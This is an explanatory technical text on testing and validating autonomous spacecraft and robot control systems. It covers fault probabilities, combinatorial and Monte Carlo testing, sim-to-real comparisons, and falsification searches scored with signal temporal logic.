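Running more simulations does not settle which distribution the cases should be drawn from. JAXA (2025) reports more than 600,000 simulated cases for the HTV-X docking system, covering different speeds and attitudes (the directions in which the craft points). That is enough to measure quite small probabilities, but the precision is misleading if the cases come from the wrong distribution.

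For hardware, engineers usually start from a failure rate λ per hour, and the chance of failure within t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt when λt is small

A valve with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour approach, and the fault tree uses this probability. The calculation assumes a constant rate, so it leaves out early failures from manufacturing defects and later failures from wear. The rate may also come from valves used in gentler conditions.

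Where neither kind of data exists, experts can give a range, and engineers can repeat the analysis at both ends of it. If the craft is acceptable at only one end, they need better data before deciding.

Engineers should not assign a probability of zero to a fault just because it has never happened. After 50 dockings without a particular fault, the 95% upper bound on its probability per docking is about 6%. A common Bayesian estimate, (k + ½)/(n + 1) for k faults in n trials, gives about 1%. Neither number is much use for a fault that ought to be extremely rare, so engineers also insert the fault into a simulation to see whether the craft survives. This shows how bad the fault would be, but not how likely it is. For faults that nobody has thought of, they can only leave spare fuel, time and distance, and provide an abort that works whatever the cause.

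### Faults with a shared cause

Now give the docking craft two laser sensors, each of which fails in 1 docking in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one docking in a million. But suppose the failures come from sunlight shining into the sensors. Glare occurs in 1% of dockings, and each sensor then has a 10% chance of failing:

P(one given sensor fails) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

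Each sensor is as reliable as before, but losing both is 100 times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent. With a third sensor, the factor for losing all three is 10,000. A simulator can account for this by first sampling whether there is glare and then sampling sensor failures based on that result.

If engineers suspect a shared cause but can't name it, they often use the beta-factor model. A fraction β of each unit's failures is assumed to disable every copy at once, which gives

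P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 5%, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 times the figure for independent failures. The first term dominates, so the accuracy of the result depends mainly on the accuracy of β, which for a one-of-a-kind spacecraft is mostly a matter of judgement.

A recent loss shows that the reliability of individual parts may matter little. In July 2026, Katalyst Space launched the Link spacecraft to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope. Link lost two of the three reaction wheels that turned it, and the company gave up the attempt. *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* (Foust, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Ghonhee Lee, said the wheels themselves had not malfunctioned. The first stopped because heat burned out switches in the power electronics, after the flight software, guidance and hardware interacted in a way that ground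 tests had not shown. The second failed in a "slightly different" situation. If each wheel had a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance of losing at least two would be about 3 in 10,000, but that calculation leaves out the electronics and software that all the wheels relied on.

### Combinatorial testing

Engineers can also look for dangerous combinations without knowing their probabilities. Suppose the docking team has three settings with two values each. Testing everything takes eight runs, but four are enough to include every pair of values:

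| Run | Lighting | Sensor | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun | Main | All working |
| 2 | Sun | Backup | One failed |
| 3 | Shadow | Main | One failed |
| 4 | Shadow | Backup | All working |

A t-way covering array is a set of test runs that includes every combination of values for every choice of t settings, so a 2-way array covers all pairs. The reduction in runs, compared with testing every combination of all the settings, grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 6 runs cover all the pairs and 12 cover all the triples. Settings with more values need more runs, because an array for settings with v values each needs at least vᵗ runs. With five values per setting, covering all triples takes at least 125 runs, and covering all groups of six takes at least 15,625.

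Combinatorial testing works if real faults depend on only a few factors. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) summarises evidence from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 15 years of recall data for medical devices, a single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors accounted for 96%. Faults in browsers, servers, databases and network software often involved more factors, but never more than six.

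These figures cover only faults that someone found and explained, and a fault with ten factors would be much harder to find. Kuhn also notes that simple faults become scarcer as software gets more testing and use, so the faults left in well-tested flight software are probably more complex than average. The number of factors also depends on how a fault is described. Kuhn counts two factors in a car's failure to see a white truck against a bright sky. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* lists four for what appears to be the same crash, adding the truck's height and angle.

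Covering arrays work better for testing combinations of settings than combinations of faults. Eight runs could cover every pair among a spacecraft's 30 automatic fault responses, but most of those runs would trigger about half the responses at once. The first response to put the craft into safe mode could hide what the others would have done. Engineers therefore have to limit the number of faults per run, which requires many more runs.

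Neural networks are harder to test than conventional flight software. A network runs the same code whatever it has learned, so checking that tests exercise every decision in the code doesn't show whether they cover its learned behavior. NIST therefore recommends measuring how many combinations of input conditions the tests include, and suggests covering 5-way to 7-way combinations. It cites a 2023 comparison on automated driving by Klück and colleagues, in which 3-way tests found every type of fault while random and search-based tests sometimes missed some. But these tests cover only the conditions that testers choose, so an array built from lighting, distance and angle won't reveal that a network reacts badly to a particular texture on the station's hull. Kuhn lists as an open question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only a few factors, and NIST calls the testing of such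 systems "an unsolved problem".

An ordinary covering array specifies the settings for each test but not when events happen, while a sequence covering array varies the order of events. Two runs, one in the reverse order of the other, can put every pair of events in both orders, but covering every order of three or more events takes more runs. Varying the order alone would not have reliably exposed the Deep Space 1 deadlock, which also depended on exact timing. In a closed loop, a thruster fault at 50 metres and the same fault at 2 metres are different tests, so each moment at which a fault could begin adds another value to the array.

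## Simulation, hardware tests and their match to flight

Once engineers have a list of faults and conditions, they test the system on increasingly realistic set-ups. The early ones allow thousands of runs, while the later ones use more real hardware and allow only a few. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for spacecraft. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes a shorter version for robots, with simulation during development and real-world trials for validation.

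| Test | Real | Simulated | Cost | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physics model | Control algorithm | Everything else, with textbook equations | Very low; thousands of runs | Bad decisions, unstable control |
| High-fidelity simulation | Control algorithm, often the flight software | Vehicle and surroundings, in detail | Low to moderate; often thousands of runs | Actuators at their limits, clashes between subsystems |
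| Processor in the loop | Flight computer and software | Vehicle, sensors and actuators | Moderate; usually runs in real time | Late commands, mismatched message formats |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight computer and some sensors, actuators or control boards | Motion and surroundings | High; needs spare flight hardware | Sign errors, sensor noise, slow actuators |
| Physical emulation | A moving mock-up, often with real sensors | Orbital motion, often at reduced scale | High; needs a laboratory and staff | Camera errors, trouble with contact or noise |
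| Flight | Everything | Nothing | Very high; often one attempt | Whatever happens to occur |

### From textbook physics to flight hardware

A simple model of a satellite turning about one axis needs only the equation τ = Iα, where τ is the torque, I the moment of inertia and α the angular acceleration. A computer solves this far faster than real time, so engineers use such models to train controllers and run early Monte Carlo tests. The equation leaves out the limit on how much torque a real reaction wheel can produce. High-fidelity simulation includes this limit, along with delays, sensor errors and moving fuel.

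*Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (Vatsal, Barath and colleagues, 2019) describes a detailed simulator for a planned Indian lunar lander. The simulator treats sloshing fuel as masses on springs and feeds the landing software artificial camera images, with computer-generated craters and boulders where the lunar maps are too coarse to show any. The team simulated 5,000 descents with it. A run passed if the lander had enough propellant and altitude at the end of its approach, touched down slowly without spinning, and landed close enough to its target.

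In a processor-in-the-loop test, the flight computer runs the real software and exchanges messages with a simulated spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the loop must be closed, because traditional processor tests often play back recorded data and show only that the code runs. Processor-in-the-loop tests usually run in real time. A TeamIndus descent lasts about 15 minutes, so 5,000 of them on one rig would take 52 days without a break. The team instead used its rig for mission rehearsals that included the ground software and operators.

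Timing software on a flight computer can also expose rare delays. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance Control Policies*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed a neural network and several safety filters, which correct its commands, on a radiation-tolerant processor. They estimated that the task needed at most ten commands a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. The network never took more than 0.16 milliseconds. One filter typically took about 8 milliseconds, but in the worst of 10,000 cases it was still calculating when it was stopped at 60 seconds, long enough to miss 600 commands at that rate. A different filter for the same task never took longer than half a millisecond. The tests did not have a simulated spacecraft in the loop, so they did not show how the delay would affect its motion.

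Hardware-in-the-loop tests add real components to a simulation, such as the board that drives the reaction wheels. Lunar Trailblazer's team missed a test of this kind, in which the final software would have moved the real solar panels.

Physical emulation makes a mock-up move as the spacecraft would. Air bearings let it turn or glide with almost no friction, while robotic arms and drones can carry it along a simulated path. Laboratories often scale down the distances, which magnifies errors. If 1 metre in the room represents 1,000 metres in space, a 1-centimetre wobble in the arm becomes a 10-metre error. Hobbs and colleagues consider this noise useful because the controller has to cope with disturbances that nobody programmed. But some of the noise comes from friction and air resistance, so it differs from what the spacecraft would meet in orbit.

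### A Monte Carlo campaign for a Mars landing

Landing teams depend heavily on simulation. *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Post-Flight Performance Assessment*, by Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues, describes the simulations for InSight, a NASA lander that reached Mars in November 2018. Each run followed the spacecraft from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. The team varied the spacecraft's position and speed at entry, the atmosphere, the aerodynamic forces, and the behaviour of the parachute, engines, navigation sensors and radar.

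The team simulated 8,001 landings in each of four dust conditions, from ordinary haze to a global storm. The target was at least 7,920 successful runs, or 99%. All 8,001 runs succeeded in three of the conditions, and 8,000 succeeded in the global storm. The team also checked each stage of the landing against its own limits. These are some of the results for ordinary haze:

| Quantity | Required | Target, with margin | Simulated 99th percentile |
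|---|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration | Under 13 g | Under 12.65 g | 8.15 g |
| Load as the parachute inflates | Under 15,000 lb | Under 15,000 lb | 14,180 lb |
| Rotation rate at heat shield separation | Under 100° per second | Under 85° per second | 91° per second |
| Vertical speed at touchdown | Under 3.4 m/s | Under 3.3 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| Horizontal speed at touchdown | Under 1.4 m/s | Under 1.32 m/s | 0.59 m/s |

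The rotation rate met the requirement but not the target. A limit on the 99th percentile still allows 80 of the 8,001 runs to exceed it, so a quantity can pass even if its worst runs would destroy the lander. Running 8,001 simulations is enough to check a 99% requirement, since the standard error on a 1% failure rate is about 0.1 percentage points, but it is too few for much rarer failures. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 would probably not appear in any of the 32,004 runs.

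Maddock and colleagues estimate the overall probability of a safe landing at about 99%. This is lower than the rate implied by the success counts, presumably because it includes the risk from rocks and slopes at the landing site.

The team kept running simulations as InSight approached Mars. They updated the atmosphere model with measurements from an orbiter and compared four options: correct the course or not, and update the landing software or not. Four hours before entry, the last full set of runs showed that the settings on board were good enough, so the team left them unchanged.

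### Simulating broken parts

The InSight inputs were mostly ordinary variations, but Aklan, Seker and colleagues (2026) also simulated faults in *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent*. They ran 1,000 descents of a small lander whose guidance recalculated its path every ten seconds. The runs varied the lander's starting position by about 10 metres and its speed by 2 metres per second along each axis. They also varied its mass, thrust, engine direction and fuel efficiency, and the strength of gravity. Ten rare faults could occur, including engine shutdown, a propellant leak, a failed sensor and a computer reset. The total chance of a fault was about 2.5% per run.

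The average landing error was under 12 metres, compared with 147 metres when the lander did not recalculate its path. This is good evidence that recalculating corrects ordinary drift, but the evidence about faults is much thinner. Only about 25 of the 1,000 runs would contain any fault. If the ten types are independent and equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25% and appears in two or three runs. There is a better-than-even chance that at least one type never appears at all. Ten types form 45 pairs, so the expected number of runs with two faults is

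1,000 × 45 × 0.0025² ≈ 0.3

A combination of faults caused the loss of Lunar Trailblazer. Any particular pair of faults would appear about once in 160,000 runs, so a campaign like this would almost certainly contain no example of a given combination.

The average error is also a poor guide to the worst runs. A single landing 5 kilometres off target would add only 5 metres to the average of 1,000 runs. The simulation tracks the lander's position and speed but not its rotation, so it leaves out the main danger of a stuck attitude thruster, which is that it turns the lander.

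Fault injection solves the problem of small numbers. Engineers cause the fault deliberately in every run, then account for its rarity afterwards:

P(failure) = P(no fault) × P(failure | no fault) + P(fault) × P(failure | fault)

Suppose all 25 runs with a fault end safely. By the 3/N rule, the chance of failure after a fault could still be as high as 12%, so faults could add up to 0.3% to the total risk. If the team instead injects a fault into 1,000 runs and all of them end safely, the upper limit on the chance of failure after a fault falls to 0.3%, and the most that faults could add to the total risk falls to 0.0075%. These lower limits hold only if the injected faults have the same mix of types, severity and timing as real ones.

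Injection also makes it practical to test pairs of faults. With five possible starting times for each fault, a team could cover all 45 pairs at every combination of times in 1,125 runs. On real hardware, testers can inject faults by unplugging a sensor, corrupting messages or cutting the power. They can run far fewer tests this way, but they don't have to guess how the hardware will respond.

### A neural network steers a satellite

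The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has run a neural network through most of these tests and flown it in orbit. In July 2026 the laboratory announced that the network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units, without human help during a single orbit (AFRL, 2026). Hobbs and colleagues describe how the team prepared for the flight and how well the tests matched it.

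The network was trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. Its task was to keep a sensor pointed within 30° of an assigned direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. The network chose a series of target orientations, called waypoints, and the ordinary control system turned the satellite to each one.

The team ran thousands of tests with a simple physics model, including combinatorial tests and adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures. It then used a more detailed simulator before running ten processor-in-the-loop tests and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests. The hardware tests used a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove reaction wheels. The team skipped physical emulation, mainly because the tests did not involve sensing or perception.

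Ten runs on the flight computer exposed two problems that thousands of simpler runs had not. The waypoint calculation contained an error, and the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor at least 45° from the Sun throughout the test. After about 1,250 seconds, the sensor pointed more than 30° away from its assigned direction because the Sun was approaching that direction and the network turned the satellite away. This was correct because avoiding the Sun was the safety requirement. A monitor and a set of guardrails ran in "shadow mode", where they could not intervene.

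The simulated orientation was within 5° of the real one for most of the test. The largest differences came as the satellite settled after big turns. Even the simple physics model matched the flight closely, which supports the team's advice to use it for most early work and save hardware tests for risky scenarios and final designs.

However, the team calculated the ground curves after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. Hobbs and colleagues point out that nobody can know that state precisely days or weeks ahead. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the physics in the simulators, but it does not test whether the team had chosen the right range of starting states before launch or could have predicted this flight.

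The team also injected no faults into the hardware tests and did not measure the actuators' forces, so the match covers only a healthy satellite. Even if all eight hardware tests had passed with the final design, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 31%. A simulated run that keeps the sensor 47° from the Sun should not count as a clear pass, because with the 5° difference the real sensor might come within 42°.

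### A failed docking on the space station

*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a less clear-cut result. The team trained a network to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to move around the station. They varied the target positions and the robot's mass during training, then tested the network in a second simulator that NASA had built for the robot.

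The next test used a real Astrobee, which floated on air bearings over a granite table 2 metres square. On the table, the robot could slide in two directions and turn about one axis, whereas on the station it can move in three directions and turn about three axes.

On 27 May 2025 the robot attempted eight manoeuvres on the station in about seven minutes. It undocked, turned and moved as commanded, but its first attempt to redock failed. The onboard software detected that the position error was too large and switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the communication link dropped out.

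The ground tests had given a good idea of the network's ordinary weaknesses. It drifted sideways and rotated more than the standard controller in simulation and on the table, and it was also less accurate in flight. Chapin and colleagues could not establish why the docking attempt failed, but they suspect that the station's movement led the robot to misjudge its position, which a stationary granite table would not reproduce. One success in two attempts is also very little evidence about docking, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

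### How often a simulated pass fails in reality

The simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between simulated and real behaviour, is easier to measure on a ground robot, which can fail repeatedly with little harm. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small rover that used a camera and a neural network to follow a taped track. They added patches of noise covering less than a tenth of the camera image and checked whether the rover left the track.

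They chose 60 noise patterns, half of which had driven the rover off the track in simulation. They tried each pattern once on the real rover and compared the result with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons:

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 also happened with the real rover, a precision of 95%. The simulation predicted 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 67%. The most important result for safety is that when the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one left it 47% of the time.

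Part of this gap comes from the difference between the tracks. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, had tighter turns and left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the results would carry over, but the difference makes it impossible to tell how many of the 28 missed failures came from the simulator's physics.

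The recall also depends on which patterns are tested. Half of the patterns in this sample had caused failures in simulation. If only 1% had done so, and 47% of those that passed in simulation still failed in reality, the simulation would catch only 2% of the real failures. The 67% figure therefore does not carry over to a system that rarely fails in simulation.

Engineers who work with industrial robots were less worried in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025). Most had little or no concern about the gap between simulation and reality, and they recognised the simulated failures from real robots. They did mention noisy sensors, moving objects and obstacles with unrealistically simple shapes. Their experience fits the rover's 95% precision, but it is weaker evidence about missed failures, because engineers can't report a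 failure they have never seen.

Even when the success rates match, the simulated and real robots may fail for different reasons. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) measures this by comparing the stages at which trials stop:

F = 100 × ½ × Σ |p_sim(k) − p_real(k)|

Here p(k) is the share of trials that stop at stage k. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in half its trials both in simulation and in reality. All the failures in simulation happen while the arm is reaching for the object, and all the failures in reality happen while it is gripping the object. Although the success rates match, F is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. An engineer who used this simulator to fix the arm would work on the wrong problem.

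The same paper calls simulation consistent with reality if the 95% interval for the difference in average scores includes zero, with 20 simulated and 20 real trials in each comparison. This test is lenient because, for a pass/fail task that the robot passes about half the time, the interval extends roughly 31 percentage points each way, so the test could miss quite a large gap.

### Validating the simulator

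Engineers usually check a simulator's parts before the whole. For example, they measure an engine's thrust on a test stand and compare it with the engine model. Such a check covers only the range they measured. Aklan and colleagues fired their lander's engine 16 times at thrusts from 1,260 to 5,630 newtons, but their simulation lets the engine throttle down to 800 newtons. The lander weighs only about 420 newtons on the Moon with full tanks, so it is likely to need the untested low thrusts for a gentle descent.

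Another check is to compare two simulators. For the Curiosity rover's landing in 2012, NASA's Langley Research Center ran one simulation and JPL ran another, described in *MSL DSENDS EDL Analysis and Operations*. A disagreement can reveal a programming error, but not a mistake both teams share, such as a wrong model of the atmosphere.

After a flight, engineers can compare the prediction with what happened, preferably for each source of error separately. The Perseverance rover had to land within 60 metres of the target it selected during descent. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* explains that the team divided this allowance among errors in choosing the target, estimating the rover's position and controlling its path. If those errors were independent, allowances of 20, 40 and 40 metres would combine to √(20² + 40² + 40²) = 60 metres. Checking only the total error could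 miss an excessive position error if the control error happened to be small.

InSight landed successfully, but it touched down 35.5 seconds earlier than predicted and more than 10 kilometres from the centre of the predicted landing area, even though it entered the atmosphere within 0.05° of the planned angle. Maddock and colleagues traced the early touchdown to the parachute opening 9.0 seconds early and the lander spending 30.9 seconds less than expected under it, partly offset by a final descent that took 4.4 seconds longer than expected. Peak deceleration was slightly above the predicted range but far below the 13 g limit.

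InSight also rolled slowly in one direction and then reversed, which had never happened in the simulations. When the team put the recorded rotation into the simulator, the centre of the predicted landing area moved very close to the actual landing site. The cause of the roll remains uncertain, partly because InSight carried no instruments to measure the air around it. The lander survived because its design had enough margin to tolerate an effect missing from the simulator.

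A spacecraft landing inside its predicted area is weak evidence that the simulator is right. In 2023, the capsule carrying asteroid samples from NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission landed inside its predicted area even though its parachute had not deployed normally.

A landing inside the simulator's predicted range can be weak evidence that the simulator predicts large errors correctly. Suppose landing errors along one direction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2σ, but the simulator predicts σ. A real landing will still fall inside the simulator's 99% range, ±2.58σ, about 80% of the time. But the simulator predicts an error beyond 4σ with a probability of about 6 in 100,000, when the true figure is 4.6%, roughly 700 times higher. It would take 14 landings to have a 95% chance of seeing even one outside the 99% range. Perseverance's landing in 2021 was only the ninth successful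 one on Mars, according to *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*, and those nine involved several different designs.

Some simulator errors would go undetected through any number of normal flights. Suppose a reaction wheel can produce a torque of at most 5 units, and a simulator leaves out that limit. As long as the controller never commands more than 5, the simulated and real satellites will behave identically. If another wheel fails and the controller commands 8, the simulated satellite will recover and the real one may not. To find the error in a ground test, engineers have to command more than 5 units from the real wheel.

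## Searching for violations of a safety requirement

Most random simulation runs come nowhere near a failure. A search can find failures in fewer runs if the computer measures how close each run came to violating a requirement and uses that measurement to choose the next disturbances. To make this possible, engineers have to write the requirement precisely enough for a program to score each run against it.

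### From a sentence to a score

Engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for how quantities such as distance and speed must behave over time. Consider the rule that a spacecraft must never approach a station faster than a limit that depends on its distance. Suppose the limit is 0.1 metres per second, plus another 0.01 for every metre of distance. If d is the distance and v the approach speed, the rule for an 80-second approach becomes

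always[0, 80] (0.1 + 0.01d − v ≥ 0)

The expression in round brackets compares the speed with the limit at one moment. STL combines such inequalities into longer requirements and gives each one a robustness score, ρ. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard definitions, which for any requirements A and B are:

- h ≥ 0 scores h, the margin at that moment.
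- "Not A" scores −ρ(A).
- "A and B" scores the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B).
- "Always A" scores the lowest value of ρ(A) during the interval.
- "Eventually A" scores the highest value of ρ(A) during the interval.

A positive score means that the run met the requirement, and a negative score means that it violated it. Here is a five-step approach:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Limit (m/s) | Limit minus speed | 20 minus distance |
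|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −30 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −20 |
| 40 | 31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.06 | −11 |
| 60 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | −4 |
| 80 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 2 |

The run's score on the speed rule is its smallest speed margin, which is 0.04 at 60 seconds. A second rule, that the craft must come within 20 metres at some point, scores 2, the highest value in the last column. The opposite rule, that the craft must never come within 20 metres, scores −2.

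Joining the speed rule and the arrival rule with "and" gives the smaller of their two scores, 0.04. But this compares metres per second with metres, and a search guided by it would focus almost entirely on speed. Dividing each margin by its starting value, 0.5 metres per second or 50 metres, changes the scores to 0.08 for speed and 0.04 for arrival, so the arrival rule is now closer to failing. Rescaling never turns a pass into a failure, but it can change which failure the search is directed towards. Corso and colleagues point out that it also requires engineers to know the range of each quantity, which they may not know in advance.

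Published rendezvous requirements have the same form. In *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023), a spacecraft must reach its target within 25 minutes and always stay out of a debris region. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) requires the craft to stay inside a cone from which it can see the docking port, and writes this as two inequalities joined by "and". Deadlines can also have a physical reason, as in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (2017), where docking must finish before the craft enters eclipse and its cameras stop working.

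### One search, step by step

Falsification looks for the disturbances x that give the lowest score:

minimise ρ(ψ, f(x)) over x

As before, f(x) is the run that x produces and ψ is the requirement. Any x with a score below zero is a failure. Suppose the disturbances in the docking example are five errors in the distance sensor, one per step. A search might go like this:

1. The program starts with no sensor errors.
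2. The simulator runs the approach and records distance and speed.
3. The program computes the score for the speed rule, which is 0.04.
4. It changes one disturbance, so that the sensor reads 3 metres too far at 60 seconds. The craft flies a little too fast and the score falls to 0.01. The program keeps the change.
5. The next change raises the score to 0.03. The program will probably reject it, but may keep it to avoid getting stuck where every small change makes the score worse.
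6. The program repeats this until the score is negative or it has used up its runs.

Step 5 is the defining feature of simulated annealing. According to Corso and colleagues, the method accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes it accept fewer such changes. The program accepts the increase of 0.02 about 37% of the time with β = 50 and about 2% of the time with β = 200. Searches usually start with a low β and increase it.

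Bayesian optimisation makes more use of past runs by fitting a statistical model to them. The model predicts the score of each untried disturbance and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The method then tests a disturbance whose predicted score is low or highly uncertain.

Tree-based path planning constructs a path to failure one short segment at a time. The planner saves the states that the simulated craft has reached, picks one, and simulates a short segment from it under new disturbances. If a 100-step run looks dangerous at step 80, the planner can simulate ten different endings from that point in a total of 200 steps, while ten full runs would take 1,000.

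| Method | What it assumes | Cost in simulator runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Each run returns a score, and similar disturbances usually give similar scores | One full run per attempt, often hundreds in all |
| Bayesian optimisation | The score varies smoothly enough to predict | One full run per attempt, often fewer in all when there are few inputs; fitting the model takes extra time |
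| Tree-based path planning | The program can save the simulator's state and restart from it with identical results | Many short segments; long missions can need a very large tree |

### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. Its falsification problems include a car with an automatic gearbox, five cars in a line, a fighter jet that must avoid the ground, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. None of them is a robot or a spacecraft. Each tool makes ten attempts to find a violation of a requirement, with at most 1,500 simulator runs per attempt.

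The table compares random sampling with the best tools in the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). It uses the stricter of two input formats, in which inputs stay constant for a while and then jump. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, then the median number of runs in the successful ones.

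| Requirement | Random sampling | Best tool, 2025 | Best tool, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10; 3 runs (FReaK) | 10; 1 run (GLLMPro) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10; 13 runs | 10; 2 runs (FReaK) | 10; 1 run (GLLMPro) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10; 42 runs | 10; 23 runs (Ψ-TaLiRo) | Same result, carried over |
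| Last two of five cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8 | 0 | 10; 1,201 runs (FReaK) | 8; 38.5 runs (CRLFal) |
| Condenser pressure stays in a narrow band | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic problem SB2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts on 15 of the 29 requirements in this format, so about half the problems are too easy to be a useful test of the tools. On the harder ones, the best tools learned how the system behaves or started with some information about it. FReaK fits a simplified model to past runs, calculates which input should come closest to a violation, and tries that input in the real simulator. It did not compete in 2026. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning with feedback during each run instead of a single score at the end.

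GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a similar tool with different prompts. When the prompt listed the car's inputs only by number, a small language model needed 25 runs on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt included the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed 1.4 runs on average and never failed. The added information lets the model use what it learned in training, such as that full throttle makes a car go faster. This would help less with an unfamiliar spacecraft whose signals have cryptic names. With their strongest model, generating and simulating each input took about 82 seconds on the gearbox problems, so the approach makes most sense when simulations are slow anyway.

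The two classical methods did less well. In 2026, ATheNA, which combines simulated annealing with hints written by engineers, needed a median of 86 runs to violate the engine-speed requirement, far more than random sampling, and it never violated the car-speed requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo, which uses Bayesian optimisation, violated the car-speed requirement in five of ten attempts, with a median of 1,226 runs, although it had to share its 1,500 runs among all ten gearbox requirements. No tool in the competition used tree-based planning through the system's states.

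Khandait and colleagues named no winner in either year, because the tools handled different sets of problems and some needed tuning for each one.

### Flat and misleading scores

The fourth-gear requirement is difficult for guided search because a gear is a whole number, so a slightly different throttle setting usually changes neither the gear nor the score. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the score stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5, and their tool failed in all ten attempts, each limited to 100 runs. ATheNA's team ignored the automatic score for this requirement and relied on a hint about the shape of the throttle and brake inputs. The tool's median in 2026 was 127 runs, three times that of random sampling. Ψ-TaLiRo had the best median, 23 runs, but optimisation did not contribute to it because that tool's first 100 runs only sample the possible inputs.

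*Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) tests whether a vehicle's parachute opens within a set time after its battery runs low in flight. The tool's checker returns only pass or fail. Engineers could give a search more information by scoring how many seconds remain before the deadline when the parachute opens.

Even when a score is not flat, it can fail to reflect progress toward a violation, because "always" counts only the worst moment. In the docking example, a disturbance that cuts the margin at 20 seconds from 0.05 to 0.041 leaves the score at 0.04, even though the craft is now close to speeding at two moments. Smooth approximations that give every moment some weight reduce this problem.

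Mixed units cause trouble in the competition too. One requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. Engine speeds run into the thousands, so they can hide the effect of the car's speed on the score. The tool ForeSee scores one part of the requirement at a time and treats the rest as pass or fail. It needed a median of 39 runs in 2025 and 87 in 2026, compared with 138 for random sampling. The difference between the two years shows that ten attempts give only a rough ranking.

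### Many inputs and slow simulators

A disturbance that can change every second for 24 hours has 86,400 values, far too many to search. Engineers therefore search over only a few values, called control points, and a computer fills in the rest. The resulting input shape limits which failures the search can find, so it is worth trying more than one. When the competition left the input shape open, random sampling found a violation of a first-gear requirement in one attempt out of ten. With inputs that jumped between constant values, it found one in every attempt, with a median of 16 runs. For the condenser in 2025, however, FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts with the open format, while no tool found one with jumping inputs.

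In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) tested a satellite model from the company LuxSpace. The satellite had to keep its orientation within 2 degrees of the target for 24 hours. The disturbances were the temperatures of four components, each with 16 control points, so the search covered 64 numbers. One simulation took about 84 minutes, so 1,500 runs would have taken nearly three months.

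The tool, ARIsTEO, ran the real simulator once and fitted a fast approximation to the result. It searched the approximation for a failure, then checked that failure in the real simulator. If the failure had been false, ARIsTEO would have used the new run to improve the approximation and searched again. For this requirement and two variants representing more serious violations, it found a real failure on the first pass, in about four hours each.

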